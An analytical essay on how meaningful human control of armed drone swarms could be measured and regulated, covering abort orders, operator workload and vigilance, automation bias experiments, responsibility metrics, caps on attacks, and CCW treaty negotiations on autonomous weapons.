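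Reach is the share of machines that receive the order. Even if each of fifty drones has a 99 per cent chance of receiving an abort order, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty receive it is only about 60 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 8 per cent. In practice the failures would not be independent, since one ridge could block the signal to a whole group of drones. A useful standard would therefore limit the number of armed drones that continue an attack after an abort order, and would require each drone to confirm the order so that the operator knows which ones haven't stopped.

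Stopping one drone may also fail to stop the attack. The Kargu is a small armed drone that can fly in a swarm. According to a Turkish newspaper cited by Kayser and Pletsch, if one drone is attacked or malfunctions, the others take over its task. This helps against an enemy, but a swarm that treated a vetoed drone like a broken one might send another drone at the same van. The veto therefore has to apply to the target and reach every drone.

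When the link fails, the drones might carry on, circle and wait, fly home, or keep searching without attacking. A drone that only listens for an abort order can't detect whether the operator has chosen not to abort or the link has failed. Engineers can solve this by having the control station send a regular signal and making the drone hold fire when the signal stops. However, if the drone waits ten seconds before it treats the link as lost, it can still attack during those ten seconds, when nobody can stop it.

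If a swarm holds fire whenever it loses contact with its operator, an enemy could disarm it with a jammer. Kayser and Pletsch quote a researcher who considers decentralised swarms especially promising, partly because they depend less on constant contact with the operator. That independence also makes an abort order unreliable. An army that wants its drones to keep attacking through jamming has to give up the veto for that part of the mission and rely on limits set before launch. It should not then say the operator can stop the attack.

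Testers can check all of this by giving the abort order at moments the crew does not expect, with some drones behind hills and a jammer switched on, and measuring how long the last armed drone takes to stop. They should report that time rather than an average, because a single drone that flies on is enough to hit the van. A complete condition might require every armed drone to stop within five seconds of the order when the link works, and within ten seconds of losing the link, though the right limits would depend on the weapon.

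### Intervening too early

After an instruction, a swarm needs time to settle before it is ready for the next one. A new order during that time can make the swarm perform worse than if the operator had waited. Researchers call this neglect benevolence, and it is a reason to doubt that an operator should intervene as soon and as often as she can.

If an operator orders fifty drones to spread out in a line facing north, each drone adjusts to its neighbours, and the formation looks disordered for the first half minute. If she sends a correction during that time, some drones will have turned already and others will not, and the swarm may break into groups that lose contact with each other. If she waits, the line forms without her help. Fan-out is based on the opposite assumption, that a machine performs worse the longer nobody attends to it.

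There is therefore a best moment to intervene. Hussein and colleagues describe a mathematical method for finding it, which requires calculating how long the swarm would take to settle after a new order given at each possible time. Because this is complicated, they suggest that designers could instead estimate the effect from simpler signs: the time since the last order, how closely the swarm is following its intended direction, and how well it is holding together. They give no figure for how much performance a swarm loses when the operator intervenes too soon, so the size of this loss in an armed swarm is an open question.

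This finding doesn't weaken the case for giving operators a quick abort button. The research concerns orders that the drones carry out by coordinating with one another, such as moving or changing formation. An order to hold fire needs no coordination, because each drone can obey it alone, whatever shape the swarm is in. "Performance" here also means how well the swarm moves or does its task, and a badly shaped formation is far less serious than hitting a column of refugees.

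The finding affects how engineers should build the abort function. If the only way to stop an attack is to recall the whole swarm, an early order may scatter the drones and make the next few minutes less predictable. A separate command that disarms the drones without changing their flight avoids this. Neglect benevolence is also a reason not to measure control by how often the operator intervenes, since that would reward operators for intervening unnecessarily.

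### A minimum review time

The most obvious rule about time would forbid any attack until a person has examined the target for a minimum period, such as 30 seconds. The control station can record when the evidence appeared on the screen and when the operator decided, so an inspector with access to those records can check compliance months later. The rule would prevent operators from approving a target after only two seconds, and would limit each of them to 120 approvals an hour, however many drones there are.

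A minimum veto window is much weaker than this rule, because it makes the drone wait without requiring anyone to review the attack. In the bottom row of the table, every drone waits the full 60 seconds, so the army complies, yet 82 per cent of the reviews come too late. A minimum review time has force only if drones may not attack without a review, and the operator is then approving attacks rather than vetoing them. A government that wants to keep the veto would have to regulate the share of windows that expire without a review.

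A rule that requires at least 30 seconds to review each target should count only the time an operator spends on that target alone. Otherwise, if she opens ten targets at once and leaves them on the screen for 30 seconds, the records may show 30 seconds for each, although she had an average of only three seconds to review each one. The rule should apply only to approvals, because nobody should have to wait 30 seconds before stopping an attack.

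The more serious objection is that a person can wait without thinking. The artillery targeter could have clicked "accept" every 30 seconds instead of every two. Experiments on automation bias test whether people catch a machine's errors, which timing a decision does not measure. A 30-second minimum would probably not have prevented the Patriot or Vincennes shootdowns, since the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and the Vincennes crew about four.

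No single minimum decision time suits every target. An operator may need five seconds to recognise a radar vehicle alone in the desert and ten minutes to work out who is inside a building. A minimum short enough for the first case is too short for the second, and commanders under pressure may come to treat the minimum as the normal time.

A law might well adopt such a rule anyway. A minimum decision time can expose decisions made too quickly for any judgement, but it can't show that the slower ones involved judgement.

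### Defences that cannot wait

Some weapons could not meet any such minimum. Close-in defences are the guns and short-range missiles that protect ships and bases. Bode and Watts list several that, in automatic mode, take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. A 30-second rule would in effect ban their use against fast missiles, and some of the people they protect would die.

Even asking permission to fire can take too long. After the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, American forces required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before firing. An army psychologist who had worked on the system for years wrote that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave so little time (quoted in Bode and Watts).

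The usual reply is that armed forces can limit these defences in other ways. Kayser and Pletsch point out that a ship's gun, unlike a roaming swarm, has a fixed position, simple targets, and users close enough to switch it off when the situation changes. War on the Rocks likewise describes automated air defences as acting "within a narrow envelope" that a human has set in advance. If that envelope contains only incoming missiles, a person has hardly anything to judge during those six seconds.

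Bode and Watts argue that decades of using air defence systems have accustomed people to operators who are formally in charge but can't really decide anything. The Patriot shows why this worry is reasonable. It was a defensive weapon meant to hit missiles, and its crew was beside it, yet it killed three airmen on its own side.

But the same case also supports the reply. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. It said the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might have kept the Tornado from matching, and would not have taken any of the Patriot crew's time. A system should therefore be exempt from a minimum review time only if there is evidence that civilian or friendly objects rarely match its target profile,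 not merely because it is called "defensive".

An exemption is much harder to justify for a swarm that hunts radar vehicles, because its drones can usually circle for another minute while someone looks at the picture. The army may lose a target, and sometimes a drone, by waiting, but the target is not seconds away from hitting anyone. A swarm that protects a town from incoming missiles is more like the ship's gun, provided that it stays near the town and attacks nothing else.

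## Operator attention and independent judgement

Testers cannot tell from a minimum review time whether an operator is thinking during that time. They would have to assess the operator herself, and could measure whether she is overloaded, whether she notices what matters (such as a van that the software has labelled as a radar), or whether her judgement changes what the swarm does.

An operator can do well on one measure of control and badly on another. Someone who has watched a single drone circle an empty field for three hours isn't overloaded, but she may miss a van when it appears. Another operator may spot the van at once but have no effect because the drone attacks before her order arrives.

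### Asking operators about their workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), which dates from the 1980s. After a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. In the full version, they also compare the scales in all fifteen possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight.

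Suppose the operator in the valley gives these answers after a mission.

| Scale | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 60 | 2 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

Her weighted score is 1,130 ÷ 15, or about 75. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which here is 58. If a rule capped workload at 60, she would exceed the limit on the weighted score but not on the plain average.

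People also differ in what they mean by a score of 80, so the scores are better for comparing one person's missions than for comparing two people. An operator who expects to lose her job over a high score has a reason to give a low one. The answers come too late to help during the mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* describes the TLX as widely accepted but unsuitable for adjusting a task while someone is doing it.

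### Reading workload from the body

Sensors can monitor an operator during the mission without interrupting her. Mental effort tends to make the intervals between heartbeats more regular, widen the pupils, and change the brain's electrical rhythms, which electrodes on the scalp can record (electroencephalography, or EEG). Software combines such signals into an estimate of workload.

Each signal also responds to other things. Fear and physical exertion affect the heart, pupils widen in dim light, and blinking or clenching the jaw disturbs an EEG. At Fort Campbell, stress seems to have inflated the workload scores. People's bodies differ too, and Longo warns that software trained on neurotypical operators may misread other operators, leading superiors to judge those operators unfit.

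Even small error rates matter when overload is rare. Adams and colleagues found overload in about 3 per cent of their estimates. Suppose an operator really is overloaded 3 per cent of the time, and a sensor system detects 90 per cent of overloaded moments but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 readings, 30 come from overloaded moments, and the system detects 27 of them. It also raises 97 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five is real.

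This affects what the swarm should do when an alarm goes off. Some researchers want it to take over tasks whenever the sensors indicate that the operator is overloaded. That may be sensible for a search drone that needs a new route. In an armed swarm, it would hand decisions about attacks to the software when the operator is least able to check them. Four times out of five, the alarm would be false and the software would take over even though she was coping. A safer response is to show her fewer targets or have the drones hold fire until she catches up. A false alarm then delays the army but doesn't reduce her control.

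Longo adds that operators often can't see why the system has changed its behaviour, and that armed forces may later make promotion or disciplinary decisions using data they collected to support operators. If operators suspect this, they will have reason to resist the sensors or avoid demanding missions.

### The effect of earlier workload

The right workload limit may depend on what the operator was doing a moment earlier. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second videos of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. Two to four seconds into each video, one drone vanished. Participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

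In the first study, 16 people watched videos of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two from one video to the next. People tended to rate their workload at or above the usual level for that number of drones after a reduction, and at or below it after an increase. For example, watching 18 drones tended to feel harder after watching 20 than after watching 16. Accuracy barely changed. Hunt and colleagues call the lingering effect of the larger swarm "workload residue".

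The second study had 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, which grew or shrank by 4 to 16 drones at a time. With changes of four drones, the ratings followed a similar pattern, though the residue was weaker. With changes of eight or more, the pattern faded, but accuracy now fell after increases and rose after reductions. Several participants commented that sudden increases were stressful.

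Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change in swarm size makes people start afresh mentally, but this is a guess, since they did not measure it. They had also predicted that larger jumps would move workload ratings further from the usual level for the new swarm size, but the ratings moved closer to it.

The residue might also come from how people answer questions. Someone who has just given a rating of 5 may drift towards 5 again, which would make ratings too high after a reduction and too low after an increase. The data show this pattern. Because small changes hardly affected accuracy, it is hard to tell from the study whether the earlier workload was still affecting people or they were just staying close to their previous rating.

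The task also differed greatly from real supervision. Nobody had to direct a drone or approve an attack, and the videos were too short to show how long the residue would last in a forty-minute mission. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

If the effect is real, however, a fixed threshold ignores the operator's recent workload. Suppose a rule allows eighteen drones per operator. One operator has had eighteen all along. Another had twenty, in breach of the rule, until the enemy shot down two. Both now comply, but the second may still be under more strain. A better rule might use the average number of drones over the last several minutes, or require a recovery period before the operator may approve attacks again. The study gives no basis for choosing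 the length of the averaging period or the recovery period.

### Whether the operator notices

Low workload can also cause operators to miss signals. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other monitoring tasks.

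A cap on workload does not prevent lapses in attention, and could make them worse if the army complies by giving operators long shifts with little to do. Testers therefore have to check directly whether an operator notices errors, both early and late in a shift. This is difficult in a real mission because nobody knows at the time which of the machine's proposals are wrong.

One solution is to insert errors deliberately. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. For a swarm, testers could add pictures of vans labelled "air-defence radar" to the operator's queue. The software would have to ensure that approving one of these pictures could not launch an attack.

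Suppose an operator reviews 200 proposals, of which 20 are planted errors and 180 are genuine radars. She rejects 16 of the planted errors and 18 of the radars.

- Her hit rate is 16 ÷ 20, or 80 per cent. It is the share of errors that she catches.
- Her false-alarm rate is 18 ÷ 180, or 10 per cent. It is the share of correct proposals that she wrongly rejects.

Testers need both figures, because an operator who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100 per cent. Psychologists combine them into a measure of sensitivity, written d′, which shows how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart:

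d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. This operator's sensitivity is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A more suspicious colleague might catch 19 of the 20 errors but also reject 72 of the 180 radars, which gives her a sensitivity of about 1.9. She is slightly worse at telling a van from a radar, and catches more errors only because she rejects more targets of both kinds. An army that cares mainly about protecting civilians might still prefer her.

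Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise result. If the first operator catches 16 of 20, her true hit rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent. Estimating it to within five percentage points would require about 250 planted errors. At 20 seconds each, they would take nearly an hour and a half of her time, so testers would have to spread them over many shifts or pool the results of a whole unit.

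Planting errors frequently may also inflate the operator's measured hit rate. If one proposal in ten is a planted error, she has good reason to stay alert. But the real error rate may be one in a thousand, and people generally miss rare things more often than common ones.

If the operator can only veto an attack, the test has to measure whether she stops it within the veto window. Doing nothing counts as a miss, however carefully she looked at the picture.

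### Experiments on automation bias

Planted errors show whether an operator catches mistakes but not why she misses them. She may be tired, or she may have automation bias, which means she sees something odd but trusts the machine anyway. Researchers have tested for this bias by giving people bad advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran such an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

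People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. This gives some reason to worry that a short introductory course on AI would make operators too trusting. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. Few participants were experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

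*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

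Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct, so this mistake was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also considered whether the adviser was trustworthy, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing.

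Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure may include people who simply kept a correct answer that the algorithm agreed with. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and an algorithm in four of the nine conditions, about 1,560 rounds should have had algorithmic advice. The paper counts 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the person and the algorithm agreed from the start. It is therefore doubtful that the figure shows people distrust good advice far more often than they trust bad advice.

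The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but the cause is uncertain. The cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the public was right 52 per cent, which is close to guessing and gave the public more reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but military training is only one possible explanation. The surveys were also three years apart, which could have contributed to the difference.

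The experiment leaves out two conditions that matter for swarms. It tested whether participants would act on bad advice, but not whether they would fail to act when the machine gave no warning, which is the typical danger for an operator with only a veto. It also did not test a reliable adviser, since about half of the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a cadet who resisted this adviser might behave differently after 500 correct proposals in a row.

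### How much the operator changes the outcome

An alert and sceptical operator may still make little difference if the machine is nearly always right. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure how much difference the operator makes, which it calls the human's causal responsibility. Its main example is a simple autonomous weapon. A machine classifies each object as a target or not, and a person makes the final decision to attack or hold fire.

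The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If an operator attacks half of all objects, then someone who knows nothing else faces the uncertainty of a coin toss, which is one bit. If she attacks every object, there is no uncertainty. In general, for decisions with probabilities p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Let X be the operator's decision and Y the machine's classification. H(X) is the uncertainty about her decision. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who already knows how the machine classified the object. Her share of responsibility is

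H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator is equally likely to disagree with either classification.

| Operator agrees with the machine | Remaining uncertainty | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| Always | 0 | 0% |

The operator in the bottom row has a share of zero, even if she studies every picture and could refuse at any time. Anyone who knew the machine's classification could predict her decision, so the same attacks would have happened without her.

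An operator who nearly always agrees with the machine may not be doing anything wrong. Douer and Meyer calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do if she shared the machine's priorities and knew how accurate it was. She should nearly always agree with a very accurate machine, and she contributes less as the machine improves. Her share falls below 20 per cent when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and is close to zero when it is more than three times hers. Because the model leaves out time, its results are the same whether she has to approve attacks or can only veto them.

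Douer and Meyer reasonably conclude that putting a human in the loop can be a formality that leaves an operator to take the blame for results she hardly influenced. But a zero share in the results of many past decisions does not show that she would have let a bad attack through, because the machine may have made no mistakes for her to correct.

The measure also does not reflect how much each decision matters. Under the assumptions in the table, an operator who disagrees once in a thousand decisions has a share of about 1 per cent. If that one disagreement saves a school bus, most people would say her presence was well worth having.

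A high share does not mean good judgement either, because the operator in the top row could be choosing at random. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested their model on 60 students playing factory inspectors. The students had to identify defective items by the length of a rectangle, with help from a classification system's red or green light. For some students, good and defective items looked more alike, which made the task much harder.

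When students with the harder task used an accurate system, the best strategy would have given them a share of 12 per cent. Their actual share was 46 per cent, because they relied too much on their own judgement of the rectangles. They would have done better to follow only the light. If the law had required operators to have a share of at least 30 per cent, these students would have met the requirement only by making worse decisions.

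The result also depends on which objects the tester counts, so an army could inflate the operator's share by counting only the objects shown to her. Suppose a swarm examines 1,000 objects, classifies 100 as targets and shows only those to the operator, who rejects 10. If the tester counts only the 100, her share is 100 per cent, because the machine classified them all as targets and its classification can't be used to predict which ones she will reject. If the tester includes the 900 objects that the swarm discarded, her share is about 11 per cent.

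The most useful finding for weapons may be that the operator's share depends on how far her priorities differ from those built into the machine. In one of the 2018 calculations, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. Her share is below 10 per cent when she and the machine's designers weigh mistakes in the same way, but rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when her threshold for attacking is very different from the machine's. An operator may therefore matter even when the machine is far more sensitive, if she is much less willing than its designers to risk hitting civilians.

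### Judging a single decision

An average share is little help in investigating one bad attack. It is also unreliable if the operator gets tired or learns during the period, because the formula assumes her behaviour stays the same. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two separate measures for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator, and the other measures how reasonable the decision was, given what she knew.

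Their example is easy to adapt to a swarm. One object in five is a real target. The machine flags an object, and on that evidence alone there is a 72 per cent chance that it is a target. On the operator's own evidence alone, the chance would be 1 per cent. Combining the two correctly gives about 8 per cent, so she rejects the object, but it turns out to be a target.

By these measures, the operator contributed 79 per cent of the information, and her decision was entirely reasonable. An investigator who looked only at the result would have blamed her for ignoring a machine that was right. The same reasoning could excuse an operator who approves a bad attack when both the picture and the machine indicated that the target was a radar, but it would not excuse the people who gave her a misleading picture.

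For the calculation to be reliable, investigators would need to know what was on the operator's screen and how accurate the machine was in those conditions. They would also need to decide how much worse it is to hit a van than to lose a radar, which is a moral judgement that the formula can't supply.

An operator also needs a real choice before anyone can hold her responsible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash, than those who had one.

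### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of the machine's proposals that the operator rejects. The control station already records it, but it is an ambiguous test of independence because a low rate may mean either that the machine's proposals are good or that the operator is passive.

Suppose two operators each review 1,000 proposals and reject 19. The first operator's machine makes 10 errors. She catches 9 of them and also rejects 10 correct proposals. The second operator's machine makes 100 errors. She catches 10 of them and also rejects 9 correct proposals. Both have an override rate of 1.9 per cent, but the first lets one error through and the second lets through 90.

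A tester can tell these operators apart by planting errors, because the tester knows how many there are. The first operator would probably catch about 90 per cent of them and the second about 10 per cent, if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Override rates are still useful as a warning. If a unit's rate suddenly falls from 5 per cent to nearly zero without a change in the software, someone should find out why. Requiring a minimum override rate would be a mistake, since operators could meet it by rejecting targets at random.

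### Operators can learn the test

Planted errors may have telltale signs, such as unusually sharp pictures or the same white van appearing every week. Operators would soon learn to recognise them and could pass the test without checking anything else. Crews would also have a strong incentive to warn one another.

Testers can make planted errors harder to recognise by basing them on the machine's past mistakes, changing them often, and inserting them at unpredictable times. They can also compare how often operators catch planted and real errors. If a unit catches 95 per cent of planted errors but only 40 per cent of the real ones that investigators later confirm, its operators have probably learned to recognise the planted ones.

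An operator who gets better at spotting vans because testers keep planting them has improved at her job. The harder problem is that testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a high score on vans is weak evidence that she would notice an ambulance under a camouflage net.

### Attention does not supply missing information

The operator who sees only a symbol and the label "air-defence radar" could be fully alert and still approve an attack on a van. The Patriot crew were also watching the screen when they misjudged the Tornado. Measuring workload would not reveal what was missing in either case.

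A test could plant errors, such as vans labelled as radars, among correctly labelled radars. An operator who sees only the label would reject the vans and the radars equally often, so her hit rate would equal her false-alarm rate and her sensitivity would be zero. The test would show that she can't catch errors, but not whether she or the screen is at fault.

To find out whether an operator missed errors because of what the screen showed, testers could give the same material to rested specialists with unlimited time. If the specialists can't find the errors either, the army has to change what the screen shows, because replacing the operator or giving her fewer drones won't help.

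Even that comparison fails when the material omits a relevant fact. If the authorities have opened a humanitarian corridor through the valley and nobody has told the control room, the specialists will approve the same attacks as the operator. Testers who don't know about the corridor will mark all the approvals correct.

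## Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks

A commander who sets a swarm's limits before launch can take hours to decide, and can ask colleagues about things no drone can detect, such as a humanitarian corridor. The drones in the valley may attack only radar vehicles, within one area, for forty minutes, and no more than six times.

### What each limit does

A limit on area determines how many civilian objects the drones examine. Suppose the software recognises every radar vehicle but mistakes one delivery van in a thousand for a radar. If the valley contains 10 radars and 200 vans, the commander can expect attacks on 10 radars and 0.2 vans, so about 2 per cent of the attacks are wrong. If she adds a nearby town with 5,000 vans and no radars, she can expect attacks on 5.2 vans, and about a third of the attacks are wrong. The share of wrong attacks measured in one area is therefore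 a poor guide to the share in another, even when the software is the same.

A limit on duration keeps the commander's information from going out of date. Suppose groups of civilians enter the valley at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one group arrives is 8 per cent within ten minutes, 28 per cent within forty minutes and 99 per cent within nine hours, which is how long the Harpy can circle.

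Limiting the types of target narrows what the software looks for. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the campaign group's response to an early CCW draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), points out that this can also exclude civilian vehicles that resemble the intended military ones. How well it works depends on the sensors. Even if the drones are meant to attack only radar vehicles, a van with a similar heat signature may still register as a match.

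A limit on the number of attacks still helps when the limits on targets, area and duration have failed. If the commander has misjudged any of these, a swarm limited to six attacks can carry out at most six mistaken attacks.

Some of these limits are harder to enforce in a swarm than in a single weapon. Each drone has a clock, so it can obey a time limit alone. But fifty drones that share an allowance of six attacks have to signal one another when they use one, and jamming may prevent that. The simplest solution is to arm only six of them, or to give six drones permission for one attack each before launch, so that no drone needs information about the others' attacks. Jamming can also affect the area limit, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may not detect that it has left the permitted area. It should hold fire whenever its position is uncertain.

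### Six attacks or forty

Suppose that 2 per cent of a swarm's attacks hit the wrong object, and that the swarm uses its whole allowance. Two formulas show what a cap on attacks achieves:

expected wrong strikes = attacks × error rate

chance of at least one wrong strike = 1 − (1 − error rate)^attacks

| Cap on attacks | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 11% |
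| 40 | 0.8 | 55% |

An expected number of 0.12 means about twelve wrong strikes in a hundred such missions. The percentages in the last column are calculated as if errors were independent, meaning that one wrong strike does not change the chance of another.

The cap does not make any attack more accurate. An army with forty targets could fly seven missions under a cap of six attacks per mission and still expect 0.8 wrong strikes in total. Unless people use the time between missions to reduce errors, the cap mainly increases the number of missions.

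The figures don't determine whether a mission is lawful either. Proportionality depends on the harm the commander expects, which can't be worked out from the expected number of wrong strikes alone because it also depends on whom the swarm hits. Hitting a full bus would do far more harm than hitting an empty van.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

The drones in a swarm usually run the same software, so whatever makes one of them misidentify a target may do the same to the rest. The average error rate of 2 per cent could also arise if the software made no mistakes on 98 days out of 100, but on the other two an unusual air temperature made vans look like radars and every attack hit a van.

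| In 40 attacks | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong strikes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of at least one | 55% | 2% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance that all forty are wrong | Practically zero | 2% |

The shared fault makes a mission without any wrong strikes much more likely, but it also makes a massacre possible. Real swarms probably fall between the two columns, with some errors limited to one drone and others shared by all. A commander can't tell from the average error rate alone which column is closer. A thousand trial attacks on one afternoon, in the same weather and against the same background, may show little more about shared faults than a single trial.

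A software fault that could affect every attack is a much stronger argument for a cap than independent errors are. A cap of six attacks reduces the worst outcome from forty wrong strikes to six, even if the commander does not know how likely the fault is. The cap would have to cover every swarm that uses the same software, because ten swarms with six attacks each could carry out sixty wrong strikes on the same day.

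A pause between groups of attacks is also more useful when errors are shared. Suppose people check what the first six attacks hit before they allow six more. If there is a shared fault, they will see that all six hit vans and will ground the swarm. This lowers the expected number of wrong strikes over forty planned attacks from 0.8 to 0.12. If errors are independent, the first six results don't help predict the seventh, and the check hardly helps. The check also fails if nobody can see the results. A drone that crashes into its target can't photograph the wreck, so the army would need another drone to do it.

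### Whether setting limits is control

The ICRC thinks that limits of this kind are part of human control. Its delegate explained why at the last session of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), held in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, the delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A gunner can't steer a shell after firing it, but he controls its effects if he knows roughly where it will land and what is there.

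Many governments hold a version of this view. Bulgaria and Denmark told the same session that control need not be constant or direct. Israel listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon as ways to exercise human judgement. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which no person can call off the attack.

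Critics reply that no person judges the individual attack. The commander has decided that radar vehicles in the valley are lawful targets, but in minute thirty-five a machine determines that the object in front of it is one of them and that nothing important has changed since launch. Sri Lanka's delegate called "indirect" control a legal loophole because it lets machines carry out attacks without real-time supervision.

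Norway and Pakistan made a narrower objection that is harder to answer. Norway accepted that a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but argued that it is not always enough, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished taking care from having the capacity to act. A commander who studies the valley thoroughly and then launches drones that nobody can recall has taken care, but she cannot act when the refugees arrive.

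Singapore worried that a requirement to act on human judgement "throughout the operation" would amount to constant supervision. Norway answered that it would only mean someone must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one. There may be no such moment when a ship's gun engages a missile six seconds after detecting it, so limits alone can be enough. A forty-minute search very probably includes one, so someone must still be able to intervene.

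The campaign group Article 36 wants limits to be a central part of any treaty, but it would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and all autonomous weapons that target people. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants the same two bans. Under this approach, an anti-personnel swarm would be unacceptable even if an army confined it to a small field for five minutes.

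### The limits in the Geneva drafts

States have discussed these limits for years without putting figures on them. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group called on states in its 2023 report to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The July 2024 draft on which Article 36 commented added a separate limit on the number of engagements.

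The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, contains the fullest list. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also states that countries "should" ensure human judgement and control through several measures. One is to restrict the scale of the operation, which includes:

- the types of targets;
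- the duration;
- the geographical scope;
- the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously.

Another limit is to keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. The draft sets no maximum area, duration or number of attacks, so a cap of ten thousand attacks per swarm would still count as limiting the number of engagements.

The next important version was the draft report of July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported it as a basis for treaty negotiations and wanted states to keep four measures of control in the draft's paragraph 36. But the ICRC regretted that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military however they are used. A civilian bus can become a military objective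 while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a drone reaches it.

The ICRC asked states to restore this restriction and to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Both proposals are easier to check than most requirements of human control, because an inspector with access to the software could look for forbidden target profiles. The inspector would still have to find out whether a profile meant to match a radar also matches a van.

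When delegations debated the measures in the final session, the chair's proposed wording still referred to the scale of operation, types of targets, duration and geographical scope, but no longer mentioned the number of engagements. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway wanted the reference restored. Norway accepted that "scale" already covered the number of engagements, but thought that requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. Denmark welcomed the deletion. China wanted to keep only the types of targets, arguing that different battles call for different approaches.

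The draft set no single duration or area, and China is right that none would suit every mission. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that the measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds" and that their details would vary from case to case. The proposed wording on scale also required only that those responsible for the weapon be able to limit its effects, not that they do so.

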